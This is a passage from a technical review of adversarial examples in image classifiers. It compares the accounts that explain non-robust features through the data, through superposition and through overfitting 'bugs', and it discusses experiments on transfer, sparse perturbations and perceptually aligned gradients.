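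- Contrastive learning (SimCLR) trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling (MAE) hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model (DDPM) learns to remove noise that the trainer has added to an image.

They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, this time with labels. Each score is the accuracy with D_R or D_NR relative to the accuracy with the original images.

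On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 with D_R but only 0.43 with D_NR. On Tiny ImageNet, the diffusion model scored 0.86 with D_R and 0.14 with D_NR, while supervised training scored 0.88 and 0.65. Robust features were therefore useful to every method, while non-robust features were useful mainly to the supervised one.

They also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other three methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Each row is a set of non-robust images made with one method, and each column is the method then used to train on them.

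| Images made with | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set was most useful to the method that had produced it, though for masked modelling the lead over contrastive learning was tiny. Perturbations similarly transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between training methods.

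Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not truly useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. On this view, non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In D_NR, the visible picture comes from x₀ and is unrelated to the label, and only a faint pattern predicts the label. Nothing in training without labels favours that pattern over the visible picture. Masked modelling and diffusion train a network to reconstruct pixels, and a faint pattern makes almost no difference to the reconstruction. Contrastive learning alters the images heavily, which may destroy fine detail. By the time the linear classifier is trained on the labels, the frozen network may have discarded the only part of the image that predicts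 them. D_R doesn't have this problem, because its visible content matches its labels.

A feature can therefore predict the label on real photographs, as the definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires, and still be hard to learn without labels. The experiment shows that the choice of learner strongly affects which non-robust features a network learns, but not that those features are absent from the data.

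The methods also differ less clearly than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's output away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

D_R did not make the other methods robust either. When D_R was built from a supervised L-infinity-robust model, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.5% for supervised training and 0.2% for the worst of the four methods. Li and colleagues infer that vulnerability comes from both the model and the data, which is consistent with the robustness gap.

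### Small parts of recognisable patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon give a different account of non-robust features. They distinguish features that respond to accidental regularities in a dataset from features that respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. A whisker detector would be easy to fool, since a faint change could add or remove whiskers, but it would respond to something cats really have. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones, and argue that ordinary networks rely on them.

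To test this, they trained networks on D_rand and D_det, which teach mainly non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, made from test photographs by the same procedure as D_R. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, a network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on images where only robust features are useful. A network trained on D_det should do worse than chance, because it has learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes.

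The table gives accuracy on test sets built with three robust models, trained against L2 perturbations of length 1/4, 1/2 and 1. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and small images.

| Training set | Test images | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_rand | CIFAR-10 | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| D_det | CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| D_rand | ImageNet-9 | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
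| D_det | ImageNet-9 | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Every result is above chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for ImageNet-9. The D_det results are better evidence than the D_rand results, because leaked robust features can't explain the D_det results. On CIFAR-10, the D_det results are only three or four percentage points above chance. The margin is larger on ImageNet-9, but 11% is too low a baseline if the nine classes are as unequal in size as in Restricted ImageNet.

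Springer and colleagues assume that robustified images contain no useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images learn non-robust features anyway. The two are compatible if drawing a large pattern into an image also draws its small parts, and Crawford and colleagues cite the entanglement result as support. But gradient descent through a robust model might also leave faint traces outside any recognisable pattern, and a network trained on D_det could learn those too.

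If the entanglement explanation is right, we should expect the difference between learners that Li and colleagues measured. Whiskers are part of the data, but a network may ignore them unless they help it predict the labels. A non-robust feature would then belong to both the data and the learner, since the pattern is real but only some learners give such a small part of it so much weight.

### More features than dimensions

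Another account places the cause inside the network, in superposition, which occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In work on superposition, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations, whether or not that property predicts the label.

A layer with two units can represent two features as directions at right angles, so that activating one doesn't change the reading of the other. To represent three features, it could place their directions 120 degrees apart, but activating one with strength 1 then changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. This side effect is called interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one input, because the interference is then small and a network can learn to filter it out. An attacker can make the interference add up by activating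 many features at once, in a combination that natural inputs never produce.

We can calculate how much this helps the attacker in a simple case. Suppose that a layer with n dimensions stores k features as directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps of one direction with all k directions, including itself, add up to k/n. An attacker who can change the features by a total L2 length of ε can then shift the reading of one feature by

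ε · √(k/n)

If all directions were at right angles, the shift would be ε. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, interference makes it 2.2 times as large. Only a fifth of the best perturbation's squared length falls on the feature under attack, and the rest falls on other features that overlap with it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that perturbations look noisy because the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. But the calculation concerns a perturbation spread over features, which need not be spread over pixels. The norm and the gradient are still needed to explain why perturbations cover the whole image.

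### Evidence from small networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were the first to connect superposition with adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension, and their vulnerability to adversarial examples rose along a very similar curve. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

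Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with an L2 perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

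The first result has a possible confounder, because sparsity changes the inputs as well as the amount of superposition. An attacker also has more features to use when a network represents more of them, even without interference. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should if anything make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLU units are active. They also point out that the trend was the same when adversarial training changed superposition without changing the data.

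Superposition is much harder to measure in an image classifier than in a toy network. In the toy networks, the number of features per dimension can be calculated from the size of the weights, because the same weights compress the input and reconstruct it. This doesn't work in most classifiers, where doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave every prediction unchanged. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features interfere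 with each other.

In the last block of layers, clean images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351. Only PGD, the stronger attack, caused a large increase, although FGSM perturbations can also fool networks.

### Whether robustness removes features or interference

Elimadi tried to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. In his experiment with 30 strong and 70 weak inputs, ordinary training kept all 100 at two of the four sparsity levels, so lack of space can't explain why adversarial training removed the weak ones.

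The size of the attack can explain it. The budget was a tenth of the average input length, which works out to about 1 or more with his settings, while the weak inputs never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could change any weak input by several times its size, so keeping those inputs would have done little to help a network trained under this attack, with or without interference.

Elimadi's other experiment gives more support to the superposition account. All 100 inputs had the same strength, so the data contained no division into robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the rest. Which features survived must therefore have depended on how the network had arranged them, so a network dropping a feature doesn't prove that the feature was non-robust in the data.

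Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classification task. Each input has a block of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network must compress the blocks into a narrow layer before choosing a class. Unlike with photographs, the researchers can recalculate the correct class after a perturbation, so they can count only the cases where the network is wrong.

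PGD perturbations almost matched the best ones calculated from the overlaps between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

The second result nearly follows from the definition of the task. A network with enough dimensions can compute the sums themselves, so any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct class. Photographs have no such rule, so an image classifier with unlimited dimensions would still have to learn which patterns indicate a dog, and it could learn fragile ones.

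In the same experiments, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently when the inputs for different classes were independent, and only 5% of perturbations transferred between them. When inputs for related classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore make separate networks vulnerable to the same perturbations, even if the perturbations work through interference.

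### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts imply different results for a network that has room for every feature it uses. Giving each feature its own direction, at right angles to the others, should remove most of the vulnerability if interference is the main cause, but it would help very little if the features themselves are non-robust, because the attacker could still reverse each one. A decisive experiment would vary superposition in a network trained on photographs while keeping its accuracy and the features it learns the same. Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in such networks, so they tested only the reverse effect, that of robustness on superposition.

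Stevinson and colleagues came closer with vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classifier and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed the image towards each class except the original and target, which would have matched automatically. They then compared these pushes with those predicted from the overlaps between the classes' directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

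These results show that interference shapes the perturbations when a layer has few dimensions. Part of the correlation is due to geometry, because an attack on a two-dimensional layer has few directions to push in. The comparison also measures the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed, so the low correlation at ten dimensions doesn't show whether the wider network was harder to fool or whether attackers fooled it just as easily by other means. Accuracy also rose with width, from 58.7% at two dimensions to 89.3% at ten, but Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in interference in ResNet-50 networks, whose accuracy varied less.

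The toy models show that either cause can make a classifier vulnerable without the other. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary linear classifier is vulnerable without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues require that each feature stored in superposition can be approximately recovered, but the classifier computes a single weighted sum, from which 10,000 coordinates cannot be recovered. In the task with block sums, the width of a layer determines whether the network is vulnerable, even though the data are the same. For photographs, the remaining disagreement is about how much each cause contributes.

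The results with relabelled images can't show whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the learner. Gorton and Lewis explain these results by proposing that a perturbation activates an interfering combination of useful features. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, a fifth of the perturbation's squared length lies along the target feature, so a new network could learn something true about the target class even if most of the perturbation worked through interference.

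A more informative test would identify the features that a perturbation activates. If the data account is right, those features should occur with the target class in ordinary photographs. If the superposition account is right, many should be unrelated to the target class in photographs and overlap with it only inside the network. Gorton and Lewis's autoencoder results give the number of active features but not their relation to the target class. The rise from 126 to 351 active features is compatible with interference, but it could also occur if the attack added many weak features of the target class to those already in the image.

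## Adversarial perturbations that carry no useful features

PGD perturbations contain useful features, but a perturbation might not need them to fool a network. Nakkiran set out to construct perturbations that fool one network but from which other networks learn nothing about the classes. If such perturbations exist within the usual size limit, a network could stop using non-robust features and still be vulnerable.

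### An attack that spares similar networks

Nakkiran expected ordinary PGD to add features of the target class. For example, when PGD changes a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it a plane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because most photographs of planes show sky. He thought of the gradient as the sum of a part that points towards real images of the target class and a random part that points away from all real images. PGD follows both parts, but he wanted to follow only the random one.

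He trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. His attack then looks for the perturbed image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y is the correct label. The first term pushes the attacked network towards predicting the target, and the second keeps the others predicting the correct label. If adding blue makes all eleven networks more likely to predict "plane", it lowers the first term but raises the second, so the sum falls little. A pattern that affects only the attacked network lowers the first term without raising the second.

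The table compares this attack with PGD. Transfer is the share of perturbations that made a newly trained ResNet-18, which was not in the ensemble, predict the target class. The last two columns give the test accuracy of a network trained on D_det (the relabelled dataset with fixed targets) built with each attack.

| Budget | Attack | Success on attacked network | Transfer | D_det, true labels | D_det, shifted labels |
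|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in L-infinity | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 in L-infinity | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| 2.5 in L2 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| 2.5 in L2 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools the attacked network almost as often as PGD does, but its perturbations hardly ever fool other networks. A network trained on images with these perturbations learns to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and learns almost nothing that helps it predict the true ones.

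The 2.5% result doesn't quite prove that features of the target class are missing. The second term of the loss could also strengthen features of the original class, which could outweigh any remaining target features. Random targets give a cleaner test, because even weak target features would then raise accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, the new network reached 11.3%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. With fixed targets it reached 7.8%, so a few target features may have remained. They warn that such leakage could be hard to remove completely.

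Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that they had never meant to claim that features are the only cause of adversarial examples, and pointed to earlier proofs that overfitting to limited data can also cause them. They argue that fixing such bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still rely on useful non-robust features. Nakkiran's experiment also implies that a network that relied only on robust features could still have bugs.

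### Overfitting to black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white, with values of 1, or all black, with values of −1. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every value, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A linear rule adds up the values and takes the sign of the sum. In a white image every value is at least 0.9, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget below 0.9 can't make the sum negative. The rule always identifies the colour, but it agrees with the noisy labels only 90% of the time.

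Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Perturbations of 0.01 could then change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable later, when it memorised the wrong labels.

To match the wrong labels, the network must classify some white images as black. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each value, so every white image is within 0.2 of one that the network classifies as black. Any classifier that memorises these labels is therefore vulnerable to perturbations of at most 0.2 per value.

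A linear approximation suggests why a budget of 0.01 was enough. Suppose the network memorises an image by adding a multiple of its noise pattern to the weights. The noise has a mean square of 0.0033 and a mean absolute value of 0.05. An attacker who moves every value in the image in the harmful direction can match the effect of the image's own noise by changing each value by 0.0033/0.05, or 0.067. If the weights contain the patterns of 1,000 mislabelled images, the change needed falls to about 0.002, because the total size of the weights grows while the effect of each image's own noise stays roughly the same. The network isn't linear, so we can't expect it to match this figure exactly.

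The squares example shows that overfitting can make a network vulnerable even when a robust rule exists. We can't infer from it how much overfitting contributes to vulnerability on photographs, because a tenth of the squares were deliberately mislabelled, unlike the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues also see the example as support for their view that the dataset matters, since networks trained on the squares stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting.

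### Measuring how far an ensemble moves

Nakkiran had to suppress shared features on purpose, so his experiment doesn't tell us how often ordinary attacks produce adversarial bugs. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks for each network they attacked, with the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds. They averaged the four networks' outputs and measured how much the average changed when they perturbed the image:

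JS_Δ = JS(ensemble's output for x, ensemble's output for x′) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two lists of probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected the ensemble, which suggests an adversarial bug. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it does between, say, a real cat and a real dog.

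To illustrate the scale with a simplified example, suppose there are two classes and the ensemble gives every clean image a 95% probability for its own class.

| Probability of the original class after the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 72.5% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 1 |

The middle row shows what we'd get if the perturbation completely fooled one of the four networks and had no effect on the other three. So a perturbation can score well above 0.10 and still fail to fool most of the networks.

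Crawford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the successful perturbations. The table includes networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights where the loss is flat.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary: accuracy under attack | Ordinary: scores below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
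| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

For the ordinary network, most of the successful perturbations at 1/255 look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. But few attacks succeed at 1/255. The share of all test images fooled by low-scoring perturbations rose from roughly 22% at 1/255 to 38% at 3/255, then fell to almost zero at 8/255. These figures count every error as a successful attack.

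Bugs still exist at larger budgets, because any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. But the budget affects which perturbation PGD finds. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, and a larger budget lets it add more of the target class's features. Crawford and colleagues similarly conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient-based attacks tend to use features when the budget is large enough.

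A high score therefore doesn't prove that features caused the error. A perturbation could fool the attacked network through a bug and also contain features that move the ensemble. The 0.10 cut-off is strict. In Nakkiran's experiment at the same budget of 8/255, only about half of the PGD perturbations made a new network predict the target class. He used different networks and a different number of steps, but his result suggests that many perturbations with scores above 0.10 would not transfer fully.

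The budget at which nearly all successful perturbations carry useful features depends on the dataset and the training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 10.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10 at 8/255. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs at small budgets as well as making features more robust. Many of the perturbations that still succeed at 8/255 appear to be bugs, perhaps because the network's features are harder to change.

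### Bugs break under small random changes

Crawford and colleagues expected perturbations that change real features to survive the random changes that a network learns to ignore during training. They used flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and slight colour changes. They compared ordinary PGD perturbations with ones made by Nakkiran's method, using a budget of 16/255.

After the random changes, 95.1% of the images with PGD perturbations still received the target label. Only 3.9% of those with non-transferring perturbations did, and 85.7% went back to the original label. The non-transferring perturbations must depend on the exact position or colour of the pixels, while PGD perturbations mostly don't.

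This fits the idea that the non-transferring perturbations exploit quirks, but closeness to the decision boundary could also explain it. The second term of Nakkiran's loss restricts the attack, so the perturbed images may end up closer to the boundary, where any small change can restore the original label. Comparing perturbations that fooled the network with equal confidence would show how much of the difference this explains.

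### Training for flat minima

Plots of example images also suggested that the loss for the target label rises steeply when an image with an adversarial bug is changed in random directions, but is about as flat around a perturbation with a high score as around an ordinary photograph. Crawford and colleagues therefore tested whether SAM would remove bugs in particular.

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds a small change to the network's weights that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. Adversarial training makes a similar change to the image instead. *On the Duality between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) suggested that SAM also teaches networks more robust features, because networks trained with SAM resist small attacks without losing accuracy on clean images.

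The results favour a different explanation. By the same rough count as before, perturbations of size 1/255 with scores below 0.10, the apparent bugs, fooled the ordinary network on about 22% of test images but the SAM network on only 6%. Those with higher scores fooled the ordinary network on about 12% of images and the SAM network on about 15%, so SAM reduced only the apparent bugs.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation must be to change the features a network uses. They computed perturbations from the ensemble's gradients and checked whether these perturbations fooled the separately trained network. The average minimum L2 length was 0.38 for both ordinary and SAM networks, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. SAM therefore doesn't seem to make the features more robust.

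The ensemble used to score attacks on a SAM network also consisted of SAM networks. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, it could raise the scores by making their quirks more similar. That can't be its only effect, since accuracy at 1/255 also rose from 66.5% to 79.1%.

### What agreement between networks can miss

The measure works if networks trained from different seeds share features of the data but not quirks. This is plausible for quirks that come from the random starting weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyzes training data that vary only along some directions. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by adding multiples of training images, so the weights keep their random starting values in the remaining directions. The paper proves that a single perturbation direction can then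 flip the label of any point in the data's subspace. Networks trained from other seeds have different weights in those remaining directions, so we expect them to respond differently to the same perturbation.

The theorem applies only when there are far more unused directions than hidden units. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this condition allows at most eight hidden units, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but doesn't describe a ResNet.

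The measure fails when all the networks share a quirk. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every photograph, but something in the architecture makes every trained network treat a bright corner as evidence for "dog". Brightening the corner would push the whole ensemble toward "dog" and produce a high score, even though the corner pixel can't help predict the class of a real photograph. Training on relabelled images would reveal the problem, because learning to associate a bright corner with "dog" doesn't help a network classify ordinary photographs.

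Crawford and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly because earlier work had found that these networks have similar decision boundaries across seeds. But that similarity could come from the data or from the shared architecture. Separate networks can also respond to the same perturbation, even one that doesn't contain the target's features, because their own features interfere in similar ways, as in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues.

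Shared training can also help attacks transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. These sensitivity patterns had near-zero similarity between standard models but consistently positive similarity between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. Plain PGD transferred between the robust models about as well as an attack designed to transfer. The paper attributes this to the training, though robust models might also have similar sensitivities because they use the same robust features.

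A more varied ensemble would help with quirks that come from the architecture, but it could also classify some useful features as bugs. An ensemble that mixed the training methods Li and colleagues compared could make this error, because perturbations transferred poorly between those methods. The same error can occur within one architecture if only some seeds learn a feature, and Crawford and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs.

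They checked the measure against training on relabelled images for only two kinds of perturbation, ordinary PGD perturbations and ones designed not to transfer. A better test would group ordinary perturbations by score and train a new network on each group. If the measure tracks useful features, accuracy on ordinary images should rise steadily with the score. We should expect some perturbations to fall between the two extremes. For example, *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) used relabelled images to test perturbations that each work on many images, and found that they carry some useful signal, but less than standard ones.

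### Whether density separates the two kinds

Nakkiran's L-infinity attack follows the same step rule as PGD. In each of the ten steps, it moves every value with a non-zero gradient entry by 2/255, up to a limit of 8/255. A value can end where it started if its steps cancel, but even if the sign of each step were random, this would happen to only about a quarter of the values, and to all three colour values of a pixel only about 1.5% of the time. The perturbations should therefore cover nearly the whole image, although they contain almost no useful features.

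His L2 attack changes each value in proportion to the combined gradient of eleven networks, so it should also change nearly every pixel. The two kinds of L2 perturbation could still differ in how evenly the change is spread, because the rule doesn't determine that.

Untrained networks are a clearer case. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step is very likely to change the answer of a convolutional network with random weights. For a typical image with d values, the step's L2 length is about the image's L2 length divided by √d.

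Their proof also implies that the step is spread out. As the image grows, the length of the gradient stays above a fixed constant g, while its largest entry m shrinks towards zero. A vector with length at least g and no entry larger than m must have at least g²/m² non-zero entries. Their bound on m implies that this minimum grows almost in proportion to the number of positions in the image. An L2 perturbation can therefore be dense even if the classifier has learned no features. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU networks.

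Sparse perturbations can contain useful features. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) trained new networks on relabelled images with perturbations under three norms. The L0 perturbations changed only a few pixels. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, where chance is 10%. The last column gives results for perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs.

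| Dataset | Norm | Random targets | Fixed targets | On noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |
| MNIST | L0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| MNIST | L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks learned less from sparse perturbations than from dense ones, but they still learned something. The 54.9% may include leaked robust features, but leakage is a less likely explanation for the 16.8% because the targets were fixed. On MNIST, sparse perturbations failed with fixed targets, but on noise the network learned slightly more from them than from dense ones. For a third dataset, of clothing pictures, Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels may not be enough to override an object that fills much of the image. That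 would also explain the MNIST results, since noise contains no object to override.

Their theory builds on the result that a linear classifier's L2 perturbations are mixtures of training images. They extend this result to networks with one hidden layer and derive similar results for sparse perturbations. The theory assumes that the training images are almost at right angles and covers much smaller perturbations than attackers usually use, so it can't predict the accuracies in the table.

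Sparse attacks also vary in how well they transfer to other networks. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) changed 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, and its perturbations fooled a network with a different architecture between 40.0% and 56.7% of the time. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes earlier gradient-based sparse attacks as transferring poorly to unseen models.

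The number of changed pixels doesn't explain the difference. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) compared two methods that limited each change to 10 steps in pixel value. One changed 14.47% of the pixels and transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 on 45.32% of images. GreedyFool changed more pixels (18.19%) but transferred on only 10.67%. The first method trained a generator on a large set of images, while GreedyFool selects pixels by following one network's gradient for each image.

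## Perturbations that gather on the object and that people can recognise

Adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features, so robust models provide a test of whether those features cause the noise in perturbations. If they do, a robust model's gradients and perturbations should follow the object, with little noise in the background.

### The gradients of robust models

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient at each pixel for standard and adversarially trained networks. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other parts of the picture that matter to people, while those of the standard networks looked more like random noise. Researchers now call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned.

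The difference becomes clearer when an attacker takes many steps towards a target class. The result is usually a grainy version of the original image if the network is a standard convolutional one, but it can closely resemble the target class if the network was adversarially trained. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports similar images from networks that used randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to get gradients that align with human perception.

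*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that most of this evidence consists of pictures. Its own examples of attacks on robust networks use a much larger budget than training did. An attacker with that budget can draw parts of the target object, so the pictures don't show what a perturbation within the usual budget looks like.

Localisation is easier to measure. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks improved weakly supervised localisation, the task of finding an object after training on image labels alone. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) cites earlier work in which robust gradients highlighted the regions that distinguish the classes and ignored distractors. Both results fit the prediction that robust models' perturbations gather on the object. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized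 Defenses* found similar sensitivity patterns among robust models, but this is weaker evidence because models can share a pattern without being most sensitive to the object.

### Whether the background still changes

A robust model's perturbations can still cover the background, since FGSM changes pixel values by the full budget even where the gradient is tiny. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the image and the gradient entries there are 20 times as large as in the background. Three quarters of the changes in an L-infinity perturbation would still be in the background, but they would account for only 13% of its effect. An L2 perturbation would also change every pixel, but less than 1% of its squared length would be in the background.

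A gradient map could show a clean object in this example, because the background entries would be too faint to see. Adversarial training can therefore move most of a perturbation's effect onto the object without reducing how much of the image the perturbation covers. To measure the size of this shift, researchers would need to compare standard and robust networks at the same perturbation budget, using outlines of the objects. Localisation scores can't replace this measurement, because they usually depend on where the strongest values lie.

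### Theorem 3 and the direction between the classes

Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical reason for aligned gradients in their Gaussian model, where the classes have means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. The classifier's input gradient is Σ⁻¹μ, and the line between the class means runs along μ. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and this line, which is 1 when the two point the same way.

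The cosine depends on μ. Its lowest possible value is

2√κ / (1 + κ)

where κ is the largest variance along any principal direction of Σ divided by the smallest. If all the variances are equal, κ is 1 and the gradient always points along μ. As the variances become more unequal, the lowest possible cosine falls towards zero. Adversarial training replaces Σ with a covariance whose variances are less unequal, which lowers κ. Theorem 3 states that the lowest possible cosine is therefore higher for the robust classifier.

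We can check this with the earlier two-coordinate example, where the means were 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations 1 and 0.05.

| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the variances, κ | 400 | 62 |
| Lowest possible cosine | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cosine in the example | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Even after adversarial training, the gradient is about 75 degrees away from the line between the means, compared with 83 degrees before.

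Theorem 3 compares only the worst cases, but the formula for the robust covariance shows that adversarial training raises the cosine between the gradient and μ for every μ, unless the variances are already equal in all the directions where the classes differ. The gradient's component in each principal direction is μ's component divided by the variance in that direction, and adversarial training brings the ratio of any two variances closer to 1.

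The theorem shows that fragile but useful directions are enough to turn a gradient away from the difference between the classes. It can't show that they cause the noise in a real network's gradient, because the theorem's model has no other source of noise. In that model, a principal direction in which the class means are equal gets no weight, whereas a trained convolutional network can respond to checkerboards and other patterns that predict nothing.

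The theorem also doesn't explain why a robust gradient follows the outline of a particular dog. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, and the average of many dog photographs is a blur. Alignment with μ doesn't keep the gradient on the object either. If planes usually appear against blue sky, the difference between the class means includes the sky.

### Whether adversarial training only smooths the gradient

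Menn and colleagues explain aligned gradients differently. They argue that adversarial training in effect minimises the L2 norm of the gradient, which removes noise, because noise adds to the norm, and fills in missing parts of the object. For example, if two equally important pixels have gradient entries of 0.8 and 0, changing both to 0.4 keeps their sum the same but lowers the L2 norm from 0.8 to 0.57.

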